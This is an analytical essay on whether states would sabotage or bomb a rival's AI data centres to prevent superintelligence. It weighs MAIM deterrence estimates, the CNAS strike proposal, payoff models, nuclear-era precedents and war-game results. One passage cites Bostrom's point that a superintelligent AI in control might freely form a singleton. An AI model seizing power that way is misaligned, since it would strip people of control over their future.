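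These conditions are demanding for the leader, which has to leave its most valuable project open to attack, let rivals look inside it, and trust them to attack only with good reason. On this account, any rival that thinks the risk unacceptable can disable a project, so the most nervous state with good hackers sets the limit for everyone. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to attack American AI, because it has no other way to compete. Russia would have little AI development of its own to give up in return for an American halt.

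### How likely is it to work?

In his IAPS essay on deterrence, Delaney breaks the argument into three premises and gives his own estimate of each, assuming that the United States leads and China threatens.

| Premise | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | about 70% |
| If so, China's attacks will delay American AI by at least six months | about 60% |
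| If both hold, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |

Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25% chance that MAIM will seriously slow American AI. They also imply about a 17% chance that China carries out damaging attacks and the United States does not back down. Delaney treats whether MAIM should happen as a separate question from whether it will. Someone who thinks safe superintelligence needs a long delay might accept some danger of war to get one. Others might prefer China to do nothing because they think a nuclear war would be worse than American domination.

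If the chance of being stopped were 25%, building would be worth 0.525 by the table above, slightly more than the 0.5 from holding back with a completely trustworthy rival. So a government with those payoffs should build. Delaney's estimates are rough, and a small increase in any of them would change the answer, but they do not support the claim that MAIM already deters everyone.

The first premise is open to doubt. China's spies can probably find out what American companies are building, but working out what it will lead to is harder. Delaney notes that influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that today's kind of AI will scale up to superintelligence. If they are wrong, they might be surprised by it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue more generally that MAIM can work only if governments already believe in it, since a government that has never heard of the rule won't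 know that it is breaking it.

### Where is the line?

A nuclear attack is a definite event, but nobody can identify the day on which an AI project becomes intolerable to rivals. Delaney finds that even the shift to AI speeding up AI research is gradual. The leader could add computing power and enlarge its training runs a little at a time, so that no single step seemed worth a war. Michael Mazarr of RAND, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to arrive through many small advances, and unevenly across fields.

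Delaney lists counterarguments that draw on a reply to critics by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja. One is that vague threats can also deter. Nobody knows what a Russian aircraft would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would shoot. Another is that attacks can show a country what its rival won't tolerate. China would probably start with minor sabotage, and the United States would then know it had gone too far while there was still time to negotiate.

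Both replies are partly right. If a builder takes ten small steps, each with a 5% chance of provoking a serious attack, it has about a 40% chance of provoking one by the end. A government that adds up these risks may stop early, but it has to add them up in advance because each step looks safe on its own. Sabotage that looks like an accident is also a poor warning, because the builder can learn from an attack only if it knows there was one. Letting the builder know gives up some of the secrecy that made sabotage attractive.

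### Would sabotage stop the project?

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues doubt the threat because they think neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. One reply on Delaney's list is that computing power is currently concentrated in a few places. A saboteur also may not need to destroy all of it. If American officials suspected that China had tampered with their models, they might not dare to use them for military purposes, and superintelligence would then give them much less of an advantage.

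Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are sceptical about cyberattacks. Even in wars involving the states with the best hackers, few cyberattacks have severely damaged their intended target. An AI project with government backing would also have much better security than an ordinary company, and might use large numbers of AI systems to find and fix its weaknesses.

They also think that deterrence can only slow AI down, because sabotaging data centres doesn't stop the improvements in chips and algorithms that will eventually leave no large target to attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would partly agree, since they also describe the standoff as temporary. But a delay helps only if governments use it to make progress, such as by learning to control advanced AI or setting up inspections. If they use it to hide their chips, the next crisis will be more dangerous.

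### Could it start a war?

China might reasonably expect fierce retaliation for an attack on American soil, and no two nuclear powers have ever fought a major war directly. Kinetic attacks on another country's civilian AI would also break sharply with custom, though cyberattacks are already common. Delaney thinks these are strong reasons for China to hold back, but adds that strategic ideas can change quickly. Mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in the 1930s. If the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan, he thinks attacks on data centres would seem much less outlandish.

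The danger depends on which kinds of attack still work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects become well protected against hackers and saboteurs, missiles will be the only way left to enforce the rule. A government might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training a secret model there. In the formula, the attacker's cost would be far above 0.06, so the threat would be harder to believe and more destructive if carried out.

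Mazarr objects that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. Deterrence kept the peace because each superpower could retaliate after any attack, which made attacking first pointless. MAIM requires each side to attack first, and to be always ready to do so. In a crisis, a government with submarines safely at sea can wait for better information, but a government enforcing MAIM must act before its rival finishes its project.

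Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still don't reject deterrence, because an unrestrained race would also raise the risk of nuclear war and they cannot tell which risk is greater. They think deterrence would deserve serious consideration if there were good evidence that a catastrophe or a decisive advantage was close and that nobody had a better way to prevent it. They also discuss the danger that states in a long standoff might train their AI systems to prevail over other people and to seek power. But states would train AI to serve their own interests anyway, so it is unclear how much worse MAIM would make this.

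### Protecting a project can provoke an attack

A builder that fears sabotage will want to protect its work. This is a problem for MAIM, which keeps the peace only while attacks are likely to succeed. Mazarr points out that a state that reaches superintelligence before being attacked could then prevent any attack. So a builder that thinks it is close has a strong reason to hurry, and its rival has an equally strong reason to attack early.

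Delaney shows that the advice changes completely with the goal. Someone who wants MAIM to work should put data centres in remote places and stop short of the highest level of computer security, so that rivals can see what is happening and can use hackers instead of bombs. Someone who wants the United States to win should strengthen the data centres, learn to train models across many sites and promise severe retaliation. The United States cannot follow both sets of advice in full. It could combine parts of them, but a half-protected project may be worse than either approach, because it is hard enough to attack that a rival needs missiles yet not so hard that the rival gives up.

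Mazarr instead proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI, and that each disperse and strengthen its systems so that neither could gain by breaking the promise. Like Frelinger and Mueller's plan for a more resilient AI industry, this would make attacks rarer, but it would also remove a reason not to build. If better defences cut k from 0.5 to 0.2, building is worth 0.58, more than even a perfectly matched halt, so both sides would keep building.

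Mazarr accepts this because he expects gradual progress to give neither side a sudden, total advantage. He wants the United States to keep investing enough to stay roughly level. If he is wrong and one last advance proves decisive, the trailing side will face the commitment problem with no good way to attack. It would avoid a war over AI but might still lose everything. Mazarr acknowledges that a single clear threshold could change how both governments behave.

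### The proposal to plan for strikes on China

Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, wrote *Superpowers and AGI*, the CNAS report that considers strikes on Chinese data centres. He describes four phases: the United States and China are both pursuing AGI, one is on the verge of it, one has it, or both have it. The proposal that caused the outcry concerns the second phase, when China is the country on the verge of AGI.

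In the report's summary, Stokes proposes the exercise on intervening against a Chinese AGI project, diplomacy with China, and preparations to copy or steal Chinese AGI if it comes first. He does not mention bombing there, but he is blunter in the longer discussion. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes him as writing that a "laggard state" could try to sabotage the leader's systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes thinks such cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He also observes that conventional bombs could destroy data centres.

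*Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, a French news report, quotes Stokes's warning that bombing would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to end in war. At an online event a week after CNAS published the report, he said that American agencies, including the Defense Department and the National Security Agency, should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify bombing. It is sensible to do this early, because a government that sets its standard of evidence during a crisis will be tempted to set it low. But an agency that has written down what evidence would justify an attack may also start looking for that evidence.

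Stokes's plan and MAIM can involve the same weapons, but under MAIM the United States would also give up its own bid for dominance. Stokes wants Washington to talk to Beijing and keep American technology from helping Chinese AI, but he does not offer an American halt in exchange for a Chinese one. Beijing would see a threat to stop China while American companies carried on. It would then put r high, perhaps at 0.8. With the other numbers as before, holding back would be worth 0.1 to China and building 0.25, so it should continue building. To deter China, the United States would have to convince it that an attack had more than a 64% chance of stopping the project. The threat would also give China a reason to hide the project if hiding it could lower that chance.

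A threat also needs to give its target a believable way out. Delaney argues that if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own, the United States would probably escalate. But if China feared superintelligence enough to attack, it would probably also be willing to limit its own work in exchange for an American slowdown, a deal the United States would find much easier to accept.

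Chinese coverage of Stokes's report was hostile. *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), published on the news portal China.com, described the report as reeking of gunpowder. The headline translates roughly as "'Utterly reckless': US think tank actually proposes 'military strikes' on Chinese data centres". Chinese readers were shown a proposal to bomb their country, with much less attention to the warnings that came with it. This is a journalist's reaction, not government policy, but it shows how quickly people in one country can see another country's contingency plan as a threat.

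### Will the rival hold back too?

A threatened builder has to ask whether its rival is really racing, and whether its own choice will affect what the rival does, because so much depends on r. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a lone racer gets 4 and the other side gets 0. They lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1 because of the danger of a catastrophe, and the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3 because finishing first may not bring a decisive advantage. They stress that the order of the payoffs matters more than the exact numbers.

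With the new payoffs, a side gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back. If the rival races, racing is worth 1 and holding back 0. So racing is never the worse choice if the rival's decision is fixed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that it isn't fixed, because racing may convince the rival that it has to race too. Suppose the rival has a 20% chance of racing if a side holds back and an 80% chance if that side races. Holding back is then worth 2.4 and racing 1.4. With these payoffs, holding back is better whenever racing would make the rival more than one and a half times as likely to race. If the rival would do much the same either way, racing is better.

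In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought that no true race to AGI had begun. Governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between laboratories and countries, and many leading models were free to download. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Stokes reports that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but that it is not the guiding aim for Chinese AI developers, as it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* similarly describes Chinese developers as competing in areas other than AGI, partly because of industry constraints and partly because of government policy.

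If that is right, an American government that expects China to build AGI anyway may be overestimating r. China has less reason to think r is low, since American companies openly say they are trying to build AGI. The two governments could therefore reach very different values of r for the same race, and only the American one would be wrong to feel that it had no choice.

Talks might bring both estimates down. The American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. A report from IFP, a think tank, recommends using the talks to prepare ways to verify limits on rapid AI progress. A paper from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, also calls for putting AI safety on the agenda of high-level meetings, because some of the worst risks cross borders. But Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and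 Global Security*, saw little sign in June of an AI arms control agreement between the two countries and called their race barely controlled.

Inspections and threats may each work only when combined with the other. In the original example, a builder that faces no threat gets 0.8 from building and at most 0.5 from holding back, so it would build even if its rival were certain to keep an agreement not to. It also builds if it faces the threat but can't check on its rival and puts r at 0.8. If inspections lower r to 0.4 while the threat remains, holding back is worth 0.3 and building 0.25, so the builder stops. A builder that was more afraid of losing control of its own system would value building less, and might keep the agreement without any threat.

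## What have states done when they could attack a rival's weapons programme?

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union did not test one until 29 August 1949. For those four years, the United States was the only country with the bomb, and it expected the Soviet Union to catch up. It had a chance to combine inspections with a threat of force, but it never attacked. Governments have since considered attacking other countries' nuclear programmes several times, and have sometimes done so.

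### The American monopoly

Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes forecasts of when other countries would get the bomb as a crucial influence on American policy in these years. Many scientists who had worked on the bomb expected the Soviet Union to need about five years, while General Leslie Groves, who had run the project, estimated up to twenty. In July 1949, a month before the first Soviet test, the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date.

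The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the United States and its allies to act before the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb. In 1946 the American government had proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control, but the Soviet Union had rejected it. In a letter to Walter Marseille, Russell (1948) said he had been urging an alliance that would threaten Russia with war unless it agreed to join and permit inspection. He wrote, "I do not think the Russians will yield without war."

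Professional strategists had slightly changed his mind about the timing. They told him that the West would be in a better position in a few years, when Western Europe had recovered and combined its forces, and that Russia would still have no atomic bombs by then. For the moment, neither bombs nor aircraft could stop the Russians from overrunning the continent as far as the Straits of Dover. The AI leader's case for delay is the same, that a party whose position is improving should not fight yet.

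They were right that the West would grow stronger, but wrong about the Soviet bomb, which came less than sixteen months after Russell's letter. An AI leader could make the same mistake if its systems improve as it expects but its rival's improve faster, so a forecast of its own progress is not enough to justify waiting.

### An ultimatum or a first strike

Scholars still disagree about whether Russell's proposal amounted to preventive war. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, says it did not, because Russell wanted to threaten war to prevent one and would have preferred a negotiated agreement. Perkins (1994) distinguishes between calling for war unconditionally and calling for it only if the Soviets refused certain terms. In a later reply to Blitz, Perkins says he doesn't mind whether people call Russell's position a form of preventive war, as long as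 they understand the condition. Russell himself accepted the description in a 1959 BBC interview, quoted in The Spectator (1996). Asked whether he had advocated preventive war against Soviet Russia, he replied, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it."

An ultimatum can be worthwhile when a strike is not, because the rival may give in. Suppose a leader has a 70% chance of staying ahead, and either a strike or thorough inspections would remove 80% of the remaining risk, raising that chance by 24 percentage points. If war would be as bad for the leader as losing 40 points, it should not strike. But if it issues an ultimatum and means it, it goes to war only if the rival refuses. The ultimatum is then better than waiting if the rival has more than a 40% chance of accepting. Russell thought acceptance unlikely, so his plan was in practice close to a plan for war.

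An ultimatum also gives the rival time to hide its laboratories. If a strike after the warning would remove only half of the risk, the rival would need to have about a 51% chance of accepting for the ultimatum to be better than a surprise attack. Someone who expects a refusal therefore has a reason to attack without warning.

The mathematician John von Neumann, a founder of game theory who had helped design the atomic bomb, preferred that option. American Heritage's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) quotes him as saying in 1950, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" According to *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, an online discussion, he had been confident even during the Second World War that Soviet spies had many details of the bomb's design, so he expected the American lead to be short. By 1950 that lead had already gone, and he was proposing to attack a country that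 could drop a few atomic bombs of its own.

Some American air force planners also saw advantages in attacking first. Gentile (2000) explains in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* that because there was no complete defence against strategic bombers, it seemed logical to destroy them before they took off. One general said, "If you want to prevent getting hit, hit." Schelling analysed this advantage of striking first, which does not depend on who is winning a race.

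Albert Einstein suggested a gentler policy. Blitz quotes him as wanting to invite the Russians into a world government and, if they refused, to form one without them while still trying to bring them in later. The equivalent in an AI race would be a coalition that goes ahead without the trailing side but lets it join later. This avoids an ultimatum, though the excluded country might fear the coalition as much as a single rival.

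### Why the United States did not attack

Confidence in its nuclear lead partly explains why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union. An official who expected the monopoly to last until 1953 or 1965 had little reason to start a war in 1947. But the United States did not attack after the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949 either. If confidence had been the main reason, the test should have made an attack much more likely.

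The United States also had few bombs at first: about nine in mid-1946, thirteen in mid-1947 and fifty in mid-1948. But *How the West Almost Turned the Cold War Hot* reports that the 1947 War Plan Broiler envisaged destroying 24 Soviet cities, and that a 1949 plan called for destroying 70. In the early years, the Americans could not have destroyed all the cities on their own list or protected their allies. A country can have a monopoly on a new weapon long before it has enough to disarm a rival, so it seems doubtful that the Americans had a decisive advantage in those years, though a participant in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* thinks they probably had one and chose not to press it.

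By 1950 the United States had about 300 atomic bombs, so the likely losses from a preventive war explain its restraint better than a shortage of bombs does. *Time*'s *Background For War* concluded that a preventive war that year would be "a blunder of tragic proportions". *Time* guessed that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 60 atomic bombs, and an attack on its bomb factories would not destroy those it had hidden. It expected the Red Army to take Western Europe in the meantime, which would be worth more to the Soviet Union than everything the Americans could destroy in Russia. The United States would then have to bomb Western Europe's cities, invade against Soviet atomic weapons, or leave the continent to the Communists.

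Russell knew about this danger. He thought a Soviet invasion would leave Western Europe "lost to civilization for centuries", but still thought war would be worthwhile because it would wipe out communism and establish a world government. So people could agree about how much damage a war would do and still disagree about whether to start one. In the model's terms, Russell put the stakes so high that C was small even for a catastrophic war.

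Moral restraint is the hardest explanation to test, because there were also practical reasons not to attack. NSC-68, a secret American policy paper of April 1950, estimated that atomic bombing alone would not make the Soviet Union surrender, and added that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. Measuring the strength of the moral objection would require a case in which an attack seemed likely to succeed with few losses, and American leaders never thought they were in that position with the Soviet Union.

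It is also possible that nobody ever made a deliberate choice. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, draw lessons from the Baruch Plan, including that policymaking may look more like "muddling through" than clear-eyed strategy. A LessWrong essay, *A Parable of Elites and Takeoffs*, retells the monopoly as if it were a story about AI and blames inertia. On this account, a plan to stop the arms race by threatening war offered politicians nothing, and the public was tired of fighting. (The parable credits von Neumann with the ultimatum, though it was Russell who urged one.)

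Readers of the parable disagreed about whether an ultimatum could have worked. One objected that, for as long as nuclear weapons remained dangerous, the United States would have had to keep inspectors in every research institution, in allied and hostile countries alike, and destroy anyone who resisted. Someone replied that inspectors could have concentrated on a few bottlenecks, such as uranium ore and the enormous amounts of electricity needed to enrich it. Another reader thought Stalin might have called the bluff, because the Americans had few bombs and might not have been able to deliver them, and because giving in once would have invited further demands. Someone else expected him to give in if the Americans threatened to kill him personally.

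The parable's defender also argued that the Cold War ending without a nuclear war does not show that waiting was wise, just as winning the lottery does not show that buying the ticket was. This is correct. The United States waited and survived, but nobody knows how likely that was, which limits what anyone can learn from the case.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) uses the American nuclear monopoly to ask whether someone with a decisive advantage would form a singleton. The United States could have tried to form one by using or threatening a first strike to stop anyone else from building the bomb, or by using its position to bring about a world government with a nuclear monopoly. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* also describes these two options. Bostrom argued that people might pass up such a chance because they are unsure that the advantage is real, find it hard to act together,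 fear the losses, or don't care very much about gaining still more power. He thought that a superintelligent AI might have none of these reasons to hold back. But he was discussing an AI already in control, and a government deciding whether to attack before takeoff still has all the human reasons for restraint.

### China in the 1960s

The Americans faced a much weaker opponent when China began building a bomb. In July 1963, President Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about joint action against the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev was not interested. In April 1964, a State Department study concluded that bombing the known facilities would put them out of action for perhaps four or five years at best. It also argued that a Chinese bomb would change the balance of power too little to justify an attack. In September, President Johnson's advisers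 decided against an unprovoked strike, and China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964.

Before China's first nuclear test, the United States was far ahead in nuclear weapons, and China had no way to strike American cities. Even so, an attack on China's programme would have had only a modest effect, because China could rebuild. American intelligence was also poor. Analysts had expected the first Chinese bomb to use plutonium, but debris from the test showed that it used enriched uranium, so they had misjudged which plants mattered most.

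The Soviet Union considered attacking China's nuclear sites in 1969, after Soviet and Chinese troops had fought along their border. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to such an attack. The American government made clear that it disapproved. By then China had tested a hydrogen bomb and had a huge army next to thinly populated Soviet territory. The Soviet and Chinese prime ministers met at Beijing airport in September, and the crisis eased.

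In each case, one superpower considered an attack and failed to get the other's cooperation or tolerance. The leading power in an AI race might also want to know what other countries would do before it attacked. But asking them would reveal the plan, and a country with only months to act may not want to take that risk.

### Iraq, Syria and Iran

Israel has been more willing to attack. On 7 June 1981 its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad. Iraq was at war with Iran and could do little to retaliate. Saddam Hussein then greatly expanded a secret uranium enrichment programme that the raid had not damaged. The Gulf War of 1991 and the inspections that followed ended that programme. Some scholars think the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb, while others think it made Saddam more determined to get one.

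On 6 September 2007, Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria had almost finished building in secret with North Korean help. Syria had missiles that could reach Israel but did not retaliate. Israel said nothing in public about the raid for more than ten years, which made it easier for the Syrian government to deny that it had lost anything important. There is no sign that Syria rebuilt the reactor. It had relied on foreign help and a single building, so it had little to rebuild with.

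Iran was better prepared, with some of its nuclear facilities in underground halls. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and American aircraft joined in on 22 June with very large bombs designed to reach those halls. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel before a ceasefire on 24 June. A leaked early American intelligence assessment estimated that the attacks had delayed Iran's programme by a few months, but in July the Pentagon estimated one to two years. Inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of uranium that Iran had enriched to 60%, close to the level needed for a bomb.

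| Target | Who was ahead | Could the target hit back? | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1945–49 | United States | yes, by invading Western Europe | no attack |
| China, 1963–64 | United States | not against American cities | no attack (estimate: four or five years at best) |
| China, 1969 | Soviet Union | yes, with a large army and a few nuclear weapons | no attack |
| Iraq, 1981 | Israel | very little | disputed |
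| Syria, 2007 | Israel | yes, but it did not | no known attempt to rebuild |
| Iran, June 2025 | Israel and the United States | yes, and it did | from a few months to two years (American estimates in mid-2025) |

Every state in the table that considered or made an attack was ahead of its target. These states already had their weapons, or in Israel's case almost certainly did, so waiting would only have brought their rival closer to having the same weapon. An AI leader before takeoff is in a different position, because each month of waiting also brings its own system closer to completion. The cases therefore need not contradict the idea that the leader waits and the trailing side attacks. An AI leader would resemble Israel in 1981 only if it had already succeeded and its rival was about to catch up.

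The likely retaliation seems to have mattered more than the size of the lead. The United States had a far bigger advantage over the Soviet Union in 1947 than Israel and the United States needed to bomb Iran, but retaliation would have put its allies in much greater danger. China in 1964 fits this pattern less well, because an attack would have been fairly safe for Americans at home and the United States still held back. It did so because the State Department thought an attack would gain little.

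In 2010, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied cases between 1941 and 2000 in which states attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another country's nuclear facilities. States were more likely to do so if they had already fought the other country, if its government was highly autocratic, and if the two had very different foreign-policy interests. By these measures, an American government would be more likely to consider attacking a Chinese AI programme, because the two countries fought in Korea, China is autocratic, and their interests diverge over Taiwan, among other things. But states consider attacks far more often than they make them, and a pattern found in nuclear programmes may not hold for data centres.

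### A framework for attacks over AI

Burdette and Demelash, of RAND, drew on studies of preventive war to ask how AGI might cause one. Import AI quotes the variables in their framework:

1. The expected shift in the balance of power, including how large and how fast it will be.
2. How well different preventive strategies would work.
3. What those strategies would cost.
4. Whether leaders think that conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway.

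The first three correspond roughly to the terms of the basic inequality, but the fourth can reverse the answer. Suppose a leader has a 90% chance of finishing first, a perfect strike would gain it 0.1, and a war would lose it 0.2. It should wait. But if it also thinks there is a 50% chance of an equally damaging war with the same rival later, which a strike now would prevent, waiting carries another 0.1 of expected loss, and attacking is exactly as good as waiting. If it thought a later war was any more likely, attacking would be better, even with a 90% chance of winning the race.

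Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first mover's advantage to last. Otherwise, a state can tolerate being second for a while. A later version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps their judgement, based on three scenarios, that war is unlikely overall, though states are more likely to start one to preserve their own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's.

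The nuclear cases give that comparison some support. Israel attacked Iraq and Syria when it was probably the only nuclear power in the Middle East, whereas no country attacked the United States in 1944 to stop it from getting the bomb. Germany and Japan were already at war with the United States, but did not know how close it was. A state that already has AGI would also have seen what the technology can do, and might use it to make an attack more effective. But the United States was once the world's only nuclear power, and it did not attack the Soviet Union to keep that monopoly. A monopoly seems to make an attack more tempting only when the state that holds it can also limit the damage to itself.

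Import AI concludes from this work that if war is more likely when leaders believe in powerful AI, teaching them about it could be dangerous, though most people would think it crazy to keep them ignorant. Keeping them ignorant is also risky, because a government that learns about a takeoff late may decide in a panic.

### Reasons to doubt that states would attack

Rendall and colleagues write that an AI race carries a "triple risk" of being overtaken by a rival, provoking a war, and losing control of AI altogether. They see several obstacles to preventive war, including that superintelligence is still only a theoretical possibility and that policymakers with no experience of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. They add that this complacency could make leaders less likely to go to war over AI, but also less likely to guard against losing control of it.

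That protection may not last. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be especially likely if a rival's best systems were evidently going through an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly designs better AI. They quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which doesn't suggest scepticism, but it is about economic competition and doesn't show that he would bomb China. They also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. This is close to the belief Burdette and Demelash consider most dangerous, and politicians may come to share it as systems improve.

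Even if the leader in an AI race waits and never intends to attack, the race could cause a war that neither side planned. Rendall and colleagues worry that states might hand decisions about nuclear weapons to AI, particularly weaker states that are losing ground. They cite the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions. A side might also enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its weapons, and so expect to do much better than it would. A state that fears a disarming strike may be quick to use its weapons in a crisis, even if the fear is mistaken.

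Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence. They want the United States to avoid provoking such a race and to improve safety, alone and with others. If they are right about China, the situation is more like 1939 than 1949, because the race that would tempt either side to attack has not fully begun.

### What players do in war games

Nobody has yet had to decide whether to attack a rival close to superintelligence, but people have simulated the decision in a game. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, played between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams represent the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft, Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. The teams divide their resources among research, safety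 and various kinds of power, can act in secret, and try to reach "radically transformative AI". Dice rolls determine whether risky actions succeed and whether the finished AI is safe.

In "quite a few" games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing its project. For example, China and Tencent might launch a joint cyber operation to halt Alphabet's project or steal its results. Players used nuclear weapons in a few games. When the American and Chinese governments left the race largely to companies, American firms tended to pull ahead and neglect safety, which sometimes provoked a violent Chinese response. War never improved the outcome, and it destroyed data centres, killed researchers and gave the survivors a reason to rush the release of their AI.

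This fits the prediction that the trailing side is the more likely attacker. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also found that building up armed forces could be less destabilizing than building up hacking power, perhaps because hacking units, unlike armies, grow in secret. In the few games where the players agreed to slow down or to develop the AI jointly, somebody usually cheated. The facilitators came to think that a good outcome often required an agreement guaranteeing the independence of both democratic and non-democratic governments. Such a guarantee would give the trailing side less to lose by waiting.

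The evidence has serious weaknesses. It comes from interviews with the three people who ran the games, who designed them partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks and don't say how many attacks occurred. Players know the game is about to end, so they have less reason than a real government to worry about the years after a war. Their choices can also depend on the moderator's assumptions about how states behave, which may be wrong. Time's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. After the American team blocked all chip exports to China, the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and the players then reacted to that judgement.

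*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a RAND exercise that put American participants in the position of a possible leader in AI. In the scenario, called Two Moonshots, the players advise the president after intelligence agencies report that China has begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the next turn, an American company says that its system has crossed a threshold for AGI and asks for government support.

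Participants often recommended more investment, looser energy rules and access to government data for American laboratories. Given the same facts, those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive responses, including ones that could make a crisis with China more dangerous. Those who worried more about threats to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Predd and colleagues do not report how many participants, if any, wanted to attack. RAND has since run many more such exercises, and its *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the total for all its simulations in the hundreds.

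Experiments with ordinary volunteers are more tightly controlled but much less realistic. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. In one sample round, the unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps and the safe choice moved the opponent only 1. A random number decided whether the race ended after that round, so players could not know in advance when it would end. Falling behind led participants to take more risks. They could not attack each other, so the experiment supports the part of the argument that losing makes people reckless, but does not test whether it makes them violent.

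### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Officials and experts regularly compare superintelligence to the atomic bomb, as Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* notes. But a nuclear test is hard to miss. American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the first Soviet test within days, and President Truman announced it less than a month later. A rival's AI project may cross an important threshold without any such signal.

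AI programmes also differ from nuclear programmes as targets. A country that loses its only reactor or its enriched uranium has to replace it, but a trained AI model can survive in hidden copies, much as the finished Soviet bombs would have survived an attack on the factories in 1950. However, using AI on a large scale takes huge numbers of chips, which are as hard to replace as a reactor, at least in wartime.

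Bombing the biggest AI companies' data centres could also do more economic harm to third parties, and perhaps to the attacker, than any strike on a nuclear site so far. These companies serve hundreds of millions of people in many countries, whereas Osirak and the Syrian reactor had few ordinary customers.

For the leader, the most important difference between nuclear weapons and AI is how much a rival stands to lose by coming second. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States, and within another decade it could threaten American cities. Having ten times as many warheads did not make the Americans ten times as safe, so coming second turned out to be tolerable. Coming second in AI could be intolerable if the leader can turn a short lead into a lasting monopoly, as Shulman and Armstrong thought possible. A trailing side that believes this has much more reason to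 attack than Stalin had in 1945, and the leader has more reason to expect an attack.

The United States and China are also harder to attack than the states Israel bombed, which had no nuclear weapons. No state has ever launched a major attack on the nuclear programme of a country that could reply with a large nuclear arsenal. Because the United States and China both have one, the cases in which a government decided against attacking are a better guide to their behaviour than Israel's attack on Osirak.
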